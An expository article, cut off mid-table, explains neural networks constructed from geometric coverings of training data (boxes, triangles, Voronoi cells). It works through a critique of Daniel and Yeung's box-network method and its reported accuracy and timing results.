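# Neural networks built from regions of the training data, and what they can and cannot guarantee

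## How the nodes of a network can stand for regions

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units, called nodes, arranged in layers. Each node combines the numbers from the previous layer into one new number, and the last layer gives the answer. Networks are often used for classification, such as identifying a flower's species from four measurements or a digit from the pixels of a scanned image. Engineers nearly always set the numbers inside a network, called weights, by making many small adjustments using a set of labelled examples, called the training data. In a much smaller line of research, designers compute the weights directly. They first enclose the training data in simple geometric regions, such as boxes, balls or triangles, and then write down a network, called a constructed network, whose nodes stand for those regions.

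### Classification as dividing a space

In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) describe someone buying mangoes. The buyer scores each mango's colour from 0 (dark green) to 1 (dark brown) and its softness from 0 (rock hard) to 1 (mushy). Every mango is then a point in a square, and any rule for telling good mangoes from bad ones marks off part of that square as "good".

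The square is an input space, which has one coordinate for each measured feature. Four measurements of a flower give a four-dimensional input space. The 28-by-28-pixel images in MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, give a 784-dimensional one. The algebra is the same as in the square, although nobody can picture that many dimensions.

### What a single node tests

A node multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, then adds up the products and a number called the bias. With two inputs x and y, weights u and v, and bias b, the result is the weighted sum s = ux + vy + b. The node then applies a fixed function, called its activation function, to s.

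The points where s is exactly 0 form a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a flat boundary in higher dimensions. The value of s is positive on one side of the hyperplane and negative on the other. The weights set the hyperplane's direction and the bias shifts it.

A step node outputs 1 on one side of its hyperplane and 0 on the other, so its output shows whether a point lies in a particular half-space. The output for points exactly on the hyperplane is a matter of convention. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, use 1, while Cattell (2016), in *Geometric Decomposition of Feed Forward Neural Networks*, uses 0. The worked example below uses 1.

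A ReLU ("rectified linear unit") node outputs s if s is positive and 0 otherwise. A ReLU node in the first layer is therefore active on exactly one side of its hyperplane, as *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) explains. On that side, its output grows in proportion to the distance from the hyperplane, so it gives more information than a step node.

### From half-spaces to regions, and from regions to classes

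A single half-space rarely matches the shape of a class. *Neural Smithing* (Reed and Marks, 1999) describes a way to build other shapes, which it credits to Lippmann. Each node in the first layer tests which side of a hyperplane a point lies on. Each node in the second layer combines several of these tests with AND, marking the region of points that pass all of them. The output node combines these regions with OR, marking the points that lie in at least one.

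Both joins are ordinary step nodes. Cattell gives their thresholds for n inputs that are each 0 or 1, with all weights equal to 1. The node computes AND if its inputs must add up to more than n − ½ for it to output 1, and OR if they must add up to more than ½. The corresponding biases are −(n − ½) and −½. The ½ only puts each threshold between two whole numbers.

For example, the triangle of points with x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ 1 needs three first-layer nodes, one for each side, and one AND node. The last two columns show how the network processes a point inside the triangle and a point outside it.

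| Node | Weights | Bias | At (0.2, 0.3) | At (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is x ≥ 0? | 1 on x, 0 on y | 0 | s = 0.2, output 1 | s = 0.8, output 1 |
| Is y ≥ 0? | 0 on x, 1 on y | 0 | s = 0.3, output 1 | s = 0.6, output 1 |
| Is x + y ≤ 1? | −1 on x, −1 on y | 1 | s = 0.5, output 1 | s = −0.4, output 0 |
| AND of the three | 1, 1, 1 | −2.5 | s = 0.5, output 1 | s = −0.5, output 0 |

The AND node outputs 1 inside the triangle and 0 everywhere else, so it stands for the triangle. The triangle is a convex polytope, meaning an intersection of finitely many half-spaces. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

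Suppose the class also includes a second triangle further to the right, with x ≥ 2, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ 3. This takes two more first-layer nodes (the test y ≥ 0 can serve both triangles), a second AND node, and an output node with weights 1 and 1 and bias −0.5. The resulting network has eight nodes and describes the class exactly. At (2.5, 0.2), the left triangle's AND node outputs 0 and the right one's outputs 1, so the output node has s = 0.5 and the network classifies the point as inside the class. At (1.5, 0.1), in the gap between the triangles, both AND nodes output 0, so s = −0.5 and the network classifies the point as outside.

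The last layer can compute functions other than OR. *More layers*, a chapter of an online course, gives the example of a triangle with a triangular hole. Six first-layer nodes test the six sides, and two AND nodes stand for the outer and inner triangles. The output node has weight 1.2 on the outer triangle, −0.6 on the inner one, and bias −1, so its sum is 0.2 for a point in the solid part and −0.4 for a point in the hole.

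ReLU nodes can also represent regions, with the signs reversed. In *A Constructive Approach for One-Shot Training of Neural Networks*, Daniel and Yeung (2019) set up each node to output 0 when a point is within a boundary and a positive number when it is outside. They use boxes, but the method works equally well for the triangle, where the weighted sums become −x, −y and x + y − 1. At (0.2, 0.3) all three ReLU outputs are 0. At (0.8, 0.6) they are 0, 0 and 0.4. The outputs add up to 0 throughout the triangle and to a positive number outside it, which measures how far the point is over the limits. A further step has to turn a total of 0 into a vote for the class.

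Reed and Marks report that two layers before the output node are enough to mark off a region of any shape. The boundaries are made of flat pieces, but with enough nodes they can follow a curve as closely as needed. Two layers are not always necessary. Reed and Marks also show a single layer of eight nodes, followed directly by an output node, that marks a square ring, which is not convex.

The first layer also limits which regions a network can mark. The three lines of the triangle example cut the plane into seven cells, one of which is the triangle. (Three yes-or-no answers could form eight patterns, but no point can have x and y both negative and x + y above 1.) Cattell proves that a network of step nodes with one output, however many layers it has, can only mark a union of the cells that its first layer cuts out. Two points in the same cell always get the same answer, so later layers cannot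 add a boundary that the first layer lacks.

### Coverings, and two ways to arrive at a network

So far the regions have been given, but in practice a designer has only labelled points and must choose regions to fit them. A covering is a collection of regions that together contain all the training points, or all those of one class. *Ensembles of Random Sphere Cover Classifiers* (Bagnall and Younsi, 2014) calls a covering by balls proper if it contains every training example, and pure if no ball contains examples of more than one class. A single ball around all the data is proper but useless for telling classes apart. A covering with a tiny ball around each example is both proper and pure, provided no two identical examples have different labels, but it barely summarises the data. Much of the work in this field therefore goes into algorithms that find pure coverings with few regions.

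The covering determines how many nodes the network has and what their weights must be. Each boundary of each region becomes a first-layer node, each region becomes a node that combines its boundary nodes, and each class becomes a node that combines its region nodes.

Conventional training works in the opposite order. As Petersen and Zech describe it, the engineer first fixes the number of layers and nodes and the activation function, and only then looks for weights. The search usually uses gradient descent, which *Interpretable and Frugal Learning Systems Employing Multiresolution Pyramids and Volterra Kernels* (2026) outlines. Gradient descent starts from random weights and computes the gradient, which gives for each weight the rate at which the network's total error on the training data would rise if that weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that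 lowers the error, and repeats until the weights settle. The common stochastic version estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at a time. Gradient descent can't train step nodes, because their output is flat on both sides of the jump, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show which way to move the weights. ReLU nodes have a slope on their active side, so they do provide a direction there.

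Daniel and Yeung object that this procedure has no rule for choosing the network's size, that different random starts can produce networks of very different quality, and that there is no criterion for when training is finished. A covering algorithm resolves all three objections, at least formally, because it determines the size and the weights and stops when the covering is complete.

A conventionally trained ReLU network also divides its input space into regions, although the boundaries of its deeper nodes can look bent in that space, as *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) illustrates. A constructed network differs in that someone chose the regions first and knows which node stands for each one.

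The six designs differ mainly in the regions they start from. The first uses boxes with sides parallel to the axes. The second uses the cells of points nearest to a given example, or balls around examples. The third uses the pieces a decision tree produces by repeatedly splitting the data. The fourth uses convex polytopes that enclose a class, and the fifth uses simplices (triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional relatives) with data points at their corners. In the sixth, each layer maps a whole region, typically a cone, to a single point.

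### Training accuracy, held-out accuracy and overfitting

Training accuracy is the share of the training examples that a network classifies correctly. Constructed networks often reach 100 percent, which is easy to achieve. *A Geometrical Approach to Constructing Neural Networks for Perfect Training-set Classification* (Hajnal, 2026) gives a deliberately naive recipe for two classes. It places a hyperplane between every pair of points from opposite classes, adds an AND node for each positive point to single it out by which side of each hyperplane it lies on, and joins the AND nodes with an OR node. The resulting network correctly classifies every example in any training set without contradictory labels. For 50 positive and 50 negative points, it uses 2,500 + 50 + 1 = 2,551 nodes, or about 25 per example.

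The labels of the training examples are already known, so what matters in practice is held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples that played no part in building or training the network. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a network that sorts pictures into dogs, bears and humans. Getting about a third of new pictures right would be no better than guessing, but getting nine out of ten right would be persuasive evidence that the network has learned something.

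Accuracy on the training data can differ greatly from accuracy on new cases. Suppose a network has a tiny triangle around each good mango in the training data and classifies everything else as bad. Its training accuracy is perfect, but it rejects almost every new good mango. This is called overfitting, where the network fits accidents of the particular sample and therefore does worse on new cases. Underfitting is the opposite failure, in which the regions are too crude to follow the real pattern.

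Sterkenburg and colleagues recount an experiment in which Zhang and others replaced the labels of an image collection with random ones, so that there was nothing to learn. Standard networks still fitted the training data almost perfectly but failed on new images, which shows that a perfect fit can be uninformative about accuracy on new data. Noise in the labels also sets a minimum gap between accuracy on the training data and accuracy on new data. If the labels are so noisy that even the best possible rule errs on 5 percent of new mangoes, a network with a perfect training score must still err on at least 5 percent of them.

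But a network can fit its training data perfectly without overfitting. With the true labels, the networks in that experiment did well on both the training images and new ones. Researchers call this benign interpolation and still dispute its explanation. One popular proposal is that gradient descent tends to settle on comparatively simple weights among the many sets that fit the data perfectly. If that is right, a constructed network would not necessarily generalise as well, since its behaviour between the training points depends on how the covering algorithm draws its regions. Bagnall and Younsi expect coverings that are both pure and proper to overfit. In *Trainable and Explainable Simplicial Map Neural Networks*, Paluzo-Hidalgo, Gonzalez-Diaz and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2023) concede that the original version of their triangulation design overfitted. Hajnal does not aim for accuracy on new data.

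### Two claims

Designers of these networks make two claims for them beyond accuracy, one of which is correctness. Daniel and Yeung call their networks "correct-by-construction", a software engineering term for systems built in a way that ensures they meet a stated specification. The argument here would be that the network must be correct because it reproduces regions that classify the training data correctly.

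The other is transparency, which has several senses but broadly means that a person can follow how the model works. Daniel and Yeung describe their network as interpretable because each node and layer corresponds to some part of the covering. Paluzo-Hidalgo and colleagues call every step of their model's decisions "understandable and transparent, and therefore trustworthy". Hajnal expects the match between nodes and the branches of a decision tree to make the network easier to interpret. Chen and Muñoz Ewald (2024) use the word "interpretable" in their title, *Interpretable global minima of deep ReLU neural networks on sequentially separable data*.

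## Networks built from boxes around the training points

Boxes are the easiest regions to turn into nodes, because each side of a box limits a single coordinate. Daniel and Yeung cover the training data with boxes that each contain examples of only one class, then give every box its own small group of ReLU nodes. (They call the boxes hypercubes, although the sides can differ in length.)

The simplest version uses one box per class, which runs from the class's lowest value to its highest on each coordinate. In n dimensions this takes only 2n numbers per class. But the boxes of different classes often overlap, and a point in the overlap has no clear class. Daniel and Yeung therefore use many smaller boxes and assign each box a class based on the training points inside it.

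### How fine a grid would have to be

One way to get smaller boxes is to draw a grid. Dividing each axis of the mango square into ten bins of width 0.1 gives 100 small squares. A square counts as good if it contains only good mangoes, bad if it contains only bad ones, and ambiguous if it contains both. Shrinking the bins eventually removes all the ambiguous squares, unless two identical mangoes have different labels.

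The bin width l needed for this depends on the separation distance l*, the smallest distance between any two training points of different classes. Daniel and Yeung ask for l to be "roughly" below l*. They need "roughly" because a box's diagonal is longer than its sides. A good mango at (0.1, 0.1) and a bad one at (0.8, 0.8) are 0.99 apart in a straight line, yet a square with sides of 0.95 can contain both. The diagonal of an n-dimensional box with equal sides is √n times its side, so for straight-line distances the safe width is l*/√n. If distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate, l < l* is enough.

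Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the largest-coordinate version of l* in several image collections, with pixel values from 0 to 1. It was 0.737 for MNIST and 0.212 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. In SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, one image appears twice with different labels, so l* is 0 and no grid can separate the classes. Leaving out three of the 73,257 examples raised l* to 0.094.

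So the classes in real data can be well separated, but the number of boxes, which grows in proportion to (1/l)ⁿ, is still prohibitive. Ten bins on each of 32 axes give 10³² boxes, which Daniel and Yeung call "essentially computationally intractable". MNIST's wide separation allows as few as two bins per pixel, but with 784 pixels that still makes 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶.

A program could store only the boxes that contain training points, which can't outnumber the points themselves. But nearly every new image would land in an empty box, because an occupied box requires it to be on the same side of mid-grey as some training image at all 784 pixels. Wide separation doesn't provide a good way to guess the labels of these images either. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) reports the same separation of 0.737 for MNIST, but a test accuracy of only 21 percent for the rule that gives each new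 image the label of its closest training image. In the same table, images of the same digit are up to 1.0 apart, so closeness by this measure is weak evidence that two images are alike.

### Cutting only the mixed boxes

Small boxes are needed only where classes meet, so Daniel and Yeung start with one large box and keep halving the boxes that contain more than one class. Their algorithm sorts boxes into four sets: pure boxes (one class), mixed boxes that it can still cut, stuck boxes (mixed, but any further cut would break a limit) and empty boxes.

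1. Find the smallest box that contains all the training points and put it in the mixed set.
2. Take a box from the mixed set. Rule out every axis along which halving would leave sides shorter than a minimum length l, or would break a limit on the box's shape.
3. If no axis remains, move the box to the stuck set.
4. Otherwise, try halving the box along each remaining axis and score each trial by how well it separates the classes. Carry out the cut with the highest score, choosing at random if several axes tie.
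5. Put each half in the pure, mixed or empty set, depending on the points inside it.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the mixed set is empty.

The procedure resembles the growing of a decision tree, except that every cut goes through the middle of a box.

This avoids the exponential growth. Suppose the limits allow four halvings on each of 32 axes, which is as fine as a grid with 16 bins per axis. Each box then results from at most 4 × 32 = 128 cuts. Among boxes produced by the same number of cuts, those still to be cut don't overlap and each contains at least two training points, so with N training points there are at most N/2 of them. The algorithm therefore makes at most 64N cuts and ends with at most 64N + 1 boxes. For 1,000 points that is at most about 64,000 boxes, while the grid would have 16³², or about 3 × 10³⁸. Daniel and Yeung report testing the algorithm in up to 32 dimensions.

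For example, suppose class A has points at (0, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 0), class B has points at (3, 7), (6, 8) and (8, 5), and the starting box runs from 0 to 8 on both axes. A cut at y = 4 puts all of class A below and all of class B above, so the covering needs only two boxes. If the first cut is at x = 4 instead, the right half contains only two points of class B, but the left half contains all three points of class A and one of class B. The left half then needs another cut, at y = 4, and the covering ends with three boxes.

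Both coverings classify all six training points correctly, but they can classify new points differently. At (6, 2), the two-box covering gives class A and the three-box covering gives class B. The training data doesn't determine which class is right, and the class assigned depends on the choice of axis, which in turn depends on the scoring rule.

### The score for a cut

The rule that Daniel and Yeung print compares the classes in pairs. For classes c and c′, with N(c) and N(c′) points in one half of the box, it computes

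f(c, c′) = (N(c) − N(c′)) / (N(c) + N(c′)),

or 0 if neither class is present. The score of a half is the smallest f over all pairs, and the score of a cut is the larger of its two halves' scores. The algorithm picks the axis with the highest score.

As printed, the rule gives higher scores to halves that mix the classes. It takes the smallest value over both orders of each pair, and f(A, B) is always the negative of f(B, A), so no half can score above 0, which is the score of an evenly mixed half. In the example, the cut at y = 4 makes two pure halves that score −1 each, so the cut scores −1. The cut at x = 4 scores −0.5 because its left half has three points of class A and one of class B. The printed rule therefore selects x = 4, even though that cut separates the classes less well.

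The formula is most likely missing an absolute value. With |N(c) − N(c′)| in the numerator, a pure half scores 1 and an evenly mixed half scores 0, as intended. The two cuts in the example then tie at 1, because a cut needs only one pure half for a perfect score. The algorithm would choose between them at random, and that choice would determine the class of every new point near (6, 2). Daniel and Yeung describe the bisection as running to a "deterministic completion", but if ties are broken at random, this is true only when the random choices are fixed in advance.

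Scoring a cut by its better half can also favor poor cuts in larger data. Suppose a box contains 50 points of each class. A cut that splits off a single point of class A and leaves the other 99 points together scores 1. A cut that puts 49 points of class A and one of class B on one side, and the reverse on the other, scores only 48/50 = 0.96. The rule therefore picks the first cut, even though it barely separates the classes.

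With three or more classes, the absolute value alone isn't enough. A half with ten points of class A and none of B or C scores 0 even though it is pure, because f is 0 for the absent pair B and C. Adding one point of class B raises the score to 9/11, or about 0.82. Iris and Wine, the two smaller datasets in the experiments, both have three classes. Leaving out pairs in which both classes are absent would fix the scoring.

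These checks apply to the formulas as printed, and the program that produced the published results may compute something else. The errors also do not harm the fit to the training data. A poor choice of axis produces more boxes, or boxes with odd shapes, but the algorithm keeps cutting until every box is pure, empty or impossible to cut further.

### Limits on shape and size

Daniel and Yeung ran the basic algorithm on Iris, a dataset of four measurements from each of 150 flowers of three species. They reduced the measurements to two coordinates so they could plot the result. The covering classified every training flower correctly, but they expected it to do badly on new ones because it assigned narrow strips deep inside one species' region to another species and left large areas unassigned.

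To prevent the strips, they limit each box's aspect ratio (its longest side divided by its shortest). With a limit of r* = 2, the algorithm can halve a square into two boxes twice as long as they are wide, but it must then cut those boxes the other way. Daniel and Yeung considered cutting long boxes crosswise afterward, but this caused nearly the same explosion in the number of boxes as the grid did.

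The limit r* has to suit the data. Halving a square produces a ratio of 2, so the algorithm would get stuck at once if r* were below 2. It would also get stuck if the starting box were ten times as long as it is wide and r* were 4, because even the best cut leaves a ratio of 5. Daniel and Yeung advise rescaling each axis first, so that the limits apply equally in all directions.

With suitable limits, no box gets stuck and every training point ends up in a pure box. If r* is at least 2 and the starting box satisfies this shape limit, halving a box's longest side never breaks the limit, so a box can get stuck only if its longest side is shorter than 2l. A box that small can't contain two points of different classes if 2l is no larger than l* (measured by the largest-coordinate distance). If l is larger, or if two identical examples have different labels, some boxes may stay mixed, and Daniel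 and Yeung give no rule for labelling them.

### Filling the empty boxes

The algorithm never cuts an empty box again, but a new point may well fall inside one, so Daniel and Yeung assign each empty box to the class with which it shares the most boundary. In two dimensions, they compare edge lengths. If an empty square touches a class A box along an edge of length 1, and two class B boxes along lengths of 0.5 and 0.75, it joins class B, whose total of 1.25 is larger. Some empty boxes touch only other empty boxes at first, so the algorithm repeats the step until every part of the starting box has a class.

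Filling can't change the training accuracy, since the boxes it labels contain no training points. It affects only new examples, where it can matter a great deal. Daniel and Yeung say that no single way of filling is likely to be best, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method beats all others across all possible problems. They don't report how filling changes accuracy. Filling stops at the edge of the starting box, so a new flower larger than any in the training data lies outside every box.

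Earlier box networks handled gaps differently. Simpson introduced boxes as building blocks for "fuzzy min-max" neural networks in 1992, according to *Dynamic Ensemble Selection Using Fuzzy Hyperboxes* (2022). In these networks, a point belongs to a box to some degree. *Data Centroid Based Multi-Level Fuzzy Min-Max Neural Network* (2016) describes how that degree falls steadily with distance from the box. A point in a gap can then be assigned to the box it belongs to most, so the gaps don't have to be filled. The output layer in Daniel and Yeung's design can do the same.

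### From a box to ReLU nodes

A box in n dimensions becomes 2n ReLU nodes, one for each side, which work like the triangle's ReLU nodes earlier. For a coordinate x with limits a and b, the two nodes compute ReLU(x − b) and ReLU(a − x). Another node adds all 2n outputs, and Daniel and Yeung write this total as Θ (theta).

For example, take the box with x from 1 to 3 and y from 0 to 2.

| Node | At (2, 1) | At (4, 2.5) |
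|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x − 3) | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(y − 2) | 0 | 0.5 |
| ReLU(0 − y) | 0 | 0 |
| Θ, the sum | 0 | 1.5 |

Θ is 0 inside the box. Outside, it equals the city-block distance to the box, which is the sum of the distances along each axis. This part of the construction is exact and works for any box in any number of dimensions.

It isn't compact, however. Each box needs 2n + 1 nodes, which is nine for the four coordinates of Iris and 21 for ten coordinates. Daniel and Yeung don't report how many boxes their coverings contained, but four boxes on Iris already use more nodes than the 32 in the hidden layer of the trained network they compare against. On the other hand, each first-layer node takes only one coordinate as input, whereas every node in the trained network takes all of them.

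### Testing the output formula

The network still has to combine the boxes of each class into a single score. Daniel and Yeung want a score of about 1 when the point is in one of the class's boxes and about 0 when it is in none. Their formula adds up a term for each box,

score of class c = sum over the boxes k of class c of (1 − Θₖ/ε),

where ε (epsilon) is a small length that sets how sharply a term falls outside its box. In their first version ε is simply 1. A final function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, without changing which class is highest.

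A term can fall far below 0, so a class can lose at a point inside one of its own boxes because it has another box far away. Suppose there is only one coordinate, class A has boxes [0, 1] and [4, 5], and class B has the box [2, 3]. The point x = 0.5 lies in a class A box, so A should win. With ε = 1, that box contributes 1. The other class A box is 3.5 away and contributes 1 − 3.5 = −2.5, which brings A's total to −1.5. The class B box is 1.5 away, so B's total is −0.5, and the network chooses B.

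Daniel and Yeung write that the formula behaves as desired when ε approaches 0, but here a smaller ε makes the result worse. Class A scores 2 − 3.5/ε and class B scores 1 − 1.5/ε, so A scores higher only if ε is above 2. At ε = 0.1 the scores are −33 and −14. Daniel and Yeung also swap the two values when they describe the desired behaviour at the edge of a box, giving 0 on approach from inside and 1 from outside.

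One repair is to put a ReLU around each term, so that distant boxes contribute 0. Class A then scores 1 and class B scores 0, which is correct. But the repaired formula can still fail when several boxes of the wrong class are close by. Suppose class A has the box [0, 0.8] and class B has boxes on both sides of it, [−1, 0] and [0.8, 1.8]. The point x = 0.4 is in the class A box and 0.4 away from each class B box. With ε = 1, A scores 1 but B scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the formula misclassifies x as B.

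The problem grows with the number of dimensions because each box can have more neighbours. Daniel and Yeung suggest setting ε to the minimum length l. Suppose a class A box has sides of length l and a class B box of the same size against each of its 2n faces. For a point in the class A box at distance a from one face, the two class B boxes along that axis contribute (1 − a/l) + (1 − (l − a)/l) = 1. Over all n axes, the total is n for class B, compared with 1 for class A. In two or more dimensions, the repaired network therefore misclassifies every point in the class A box, including the training points that gave the box its class.

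Either of two changes restores the guarantee. The first is to keep the ReLU around each term and make ε no larger than Θ, the smallest distance from any training point to a box of another class. All the wrong classes then score exactly 0. The second is to score each class by its largest term instead of the sum, which works for any ε. The table gives the scores under each rule, with ε = 1. Class A is the right answer in both cases.

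| Rule | A has two boxes, one far away | A lies between two B boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Printed sum | A −1.5, B −0.5: wrong | A 1, B 1.2: wrong |
| Sum with a ReLU around each term | A 1, B 0: right | A 1, B 1.2: wrong |
| Largest term | A 1, B −0.5: right | A 1, B 0.6: right |

Taking the largest term selects the class with the nearest box. ReLU nodes can compute this maximum, because the larger of two numbers p and q is p + ReLU(q − p). This rule also gives an answer in empty regions and outside the starting box, as the fuzzy min-max networks do, so the filling step becomes optional.

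Both repairs leave one exception. A training point that lies exactly on a face shared by boxes of different classes has Θ = 0 for both, so the classes tie. This can happen when measurements are rounded. Sepal lengths in Iris run from 4.3 to 7.9 centimetres in steps of a tenth, so a first cut on that axis would fall at exactly 6.1, which is a possible measurement. Such ties are unlikely when the coordinates are mixtures of several measurements, as they were in the experiments.

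Daniel and Yeung's program may well combine the boxes in some other way. Their networks classified about 95 percent of new Iris flowers correctly, which would be surprising if far-away boxes could outweigh the right one. They also report that a finite ε, which softens the edges of the boxes, sometimes improved accuracy on new data, though they give no figures. That softening also allows neighbouring boxes to outweigh the right one when the network adds up their terms.

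### Results against a trained network

Daniel and Yeung tested their networks on Iris, Wine and MNIST. Wine contains 13 chemical and physical measurements for each of 178 wines from three grape varieties. For each dataset they made 20 random splits, building the network from 70 percent of the examples and testing it on the other 30 percent.

They first applied principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the original measurements with new coordinates. Each coordinate is a weighted sum of all the measurements, so the side of a box no longer limits a single measurement. The first coordinate follows the direction in which the data varies most, and each later one follows the direction of most remaining variation. They kept only the first few coordinates, which reduced each MNIST input from 784 pixels to ten coordinates.

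For comparison, they trained an ordinary network with one hidden layer of 32 nodes. They had tried one to three layers with 8 to 128 nodes each and found little difference. They stopped training when performance seemed, by eye, to have levelled off. The table gives mean held-out accuracy over the 20 splits, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Data | Box network | Trained network | Time, box network | Time, trained network |
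|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, 2 coordinates | 95% (3.6) | 73% (24) | 32 ms | 87 ms |
| Iris, 3 coordinates | 96% (2.8) | 77% (22) | 38 ms | 85 ms |
| Iris, 4 coordinates | 96% (2.3) | 75% (19) | 45 ms | 85 ms |
| Wine | 87% (4.4) | 82% (17) | 199 ms | 123 ms |
| MNIST, 200 images | 62% (5.0) | 64% (11) | 512 ms | 124 ms |
| MNIST, 2,000 images | 76% (1.9) | 75% (8) | 22 s | 330 ms |
| MNIST, 2,000 images, longer training | – | 79% (10) | – | 4.04 s |

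The abstract claims "equal or superior levels of training and test classification accuracy with reduced training time". The published figures cover only held-out accuracy, not training accuracy. The box network was clearly more accurate on Iris. Its five-point lead on Wine is less certain, because a standard deviation of 17 points over 20 runs leaves the trained network's mean uncertain by about four points. On MNIST the two methods were about level, and the trained network led by three points after longer training, a gap that could also be due to chance.

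MNIST is hard for boxes because the points are so sparse. Each covering used 140 of the 200 images. If every cut divided the points evenly, seven cuts would leave about one point in each box. A typical box would then have been cut along at most seven of the ten axes, and would span the full range of the data along the others. Ten times as many images would allow only three or four more cuts.

### What ordinary classifiers score on Iris and Wine

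The lead on Iris depends on a trained network that classified only 73 to 77 percent of the flowers correctly, which is very low for this dataset. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Iris* page calls it "an exceedingly simple domain" and notes that a flat boundary separates one species from the other two. A classifier that recognised only that species and gave the rest a single label would be right for two thirds of the flowers.

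Standard methods do much better without special tuning. In *EasyClassifier*, Hassanat and Altarawneh (2026) ran a set of common classifiers with their default settings and reported 95.3 percent on Iris, always testing on flowers that were not used to train or choose the classifier. When they trained on half of the data, the score on the other half was 92.0 percent. *Classification using quantum kernels in a radial basis function network* (2025) used the same 70/30 division as Daniel and Yeung. Two support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, each scored 97.8 percent (44 of the 45 test flowers), and an ordinary trained network scored 100 percent. *Self-organizing Architecture of Receptron Units* (2026) quotes lower figures of 94.7 percent for a support vector machine and 89.4 percent for a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

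The box network's 95 to 96 percent on Iris is a normal score for a working classifier. The comparison is fair with four coordinates, because PCA then only rotates the data and loses nothing. The trained network's score is unusual, and its mean of 75 percent with a standard deviation around 20 points suggests that some runs did well and others largely failed. Daniel and Yeung found that its accuracy depended far more on the random starting weights than on training time. The result reflects how they trained this network more than what gradient descent can do on Iris.

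On Wine, the box network's 87 percent and the trained network's 82 percent are both low compared with other results. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Wine* (1991) page calls the data good for a first test of a new classifier, "but not very challenging". Hassanat and Altarawneh trained on half of the wines and scored 97.9 percent on the other half, averaging the accuracy over the three varieties. In *Self-Normalizing Neural Networks* (2017), seven kinds of trained network scored between 91 and 98 percent. Daniel and Yeung say their result doesn't show that 82 percent is the best a trained network can do.

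Part of the shortfall may come from data preparation rather than the boxes. The measurements in Wine have very different scales, and the repository suggests standardising them for scale-sensitive methods. When Hassanat and Altarawneh skipped this step for a five-nearest-neighbour classifier using straight-line distance, its score fell to 67.4 percent. Daniel and Yeung recommend rescaling in general but don't say whether they did it for Wine, or how many PCA coordinates they kept. A rerun on standardised measurements would show how much of the gap is due to the boxes.

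### Speed and repeatability

The paper's conclusion also claims "far less training time". This was true only on Iris, where the box network was about two to three times as fast as the trained network. It took 1.6 times as long on Wine and four times as long on 200 MNIST images. On 2,000 images, it took about 67 times as long as the shorter training run and more than five times as long as the longer one.

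Daniel and Yeung write that the algorithm's running time grows roughly linearly with the number of training points and only weakly with the number of dimensions. The Iris timings fit the claim about dimensions, since doubling the coordinates from two to four added about 40 percent. But on MNIST, ten times as many images took 43 times as long (22 seconds against 0.512), which is much faster than linear growth. If that rate continued, another tenfold increase, to 20,000 images, would take about 16 minutes. Two timings can't establish a growth law, and the halving itself may still be close to linear. The filling step may explain the extra time, because it has to find which boxes touch, and comparing every pair takes time proportional to the square of the number of boxes.

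The claim about repeatability is much better supported. The box network's accuracy varied by 2 to 5 points between runs, and the trained network's by 8 to 24. Some variation is unavoidable, because each run tests on a different random selection of examples. If a classifier is right on 96 percent of all Iris flowers, chance alone would make its score on 45 of them vary by about 2.9 points, and the box network's score varied by 2.3 to 3.6. The same calculation gives 4.6 points for Wine, 6.3 for the smaller MNIST test and 1.7 for the larger one, where the box network's actual figures were 4.4, 5.0 and 1.9. The choice of test examples can therefore explain almost all of the box network's variation, and the random ties add little detectable variation. For the trained network on 2,000 images, the choice of test examples explains less than 2 of the 8 to 10 points, so most of the variation comes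 from the training itself.

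## Networks built from nearest-example cells and from balls

The sides of a box run parallel to the axes, so rotating the data changes the covering that Daniel and Yeung's algorithm produces, but it does not change straight-line distances. The simplest classifier that uses these distances is the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new point the label of the closest training example. Around 1990, researchers worked out how to write this rule as a network of step nodes. Older methods draw balls around selected examples and usually need far fewer nodes.

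### One cell for every example

The nearest-neighbour rule divides the input space into cells, one for each training example. Each cell contains the points at least as close to its example as to any other. Together, the cells form a Voronoi diagram. The border between two neighbouring cells lies on the perpendicular bisector of their examples, the hyperplane that crosses the line segment between them at a right angle at its midpoint. Every cell is therefore an intersection of half-spaces, as the triangles were.

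*Nearest neighbor pattern classification perceptrons* (Murphy, 1990) presented a three-layer network that computes the nearest-neighbor rule. *Neural network design using Voronoi diagrams* (Bose and Garga, 1993) used the Voronoi diagram to determine the number of layers, the number of nodes in each layer and their weights. First-layer nodes test which side of each bisector an input lies on, an AND node marks each cell, and an OR node joins the cells of each class.

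A first-layer node has to decide whether a point x is closer to an example p or to an example q. Write p·x for the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and |x| for the length of x. The difference between the squared distances is

|x − q|² − |x − p|² = 2(p − q)·x − (|p|² − |q|²).

The term |x|² appears in both squared distances and cancels, leaving a weighted sum. Halving this sum gives a node with weights p − q and bias −½(|p|² − |q|²), which outputs 1 when x is closer to p than to q.

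For example, suppose class A has the examples P = (0, 0) and Q = (4, 0), and class B has the example R = (2, 4). The table shows what the network computes for two new points.

| Node | Weighted sum | At (3, 0.5) | At (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁: closer to P than to Q? | −4x + 8 | −4, output 0 | −4, output 0 |
| h₂: closer to P than to R? | −2x − 4y + 10 | 2, output 1 | −8, output 0 |
| h₃: closer to Q than to R? | 2x − 4y + 2 | 6, output 1 | −4, output 0 |
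| Cell of P | h₁ + h₂ − 1.5 | −0.5, output 0 | −1.5, output 0 |
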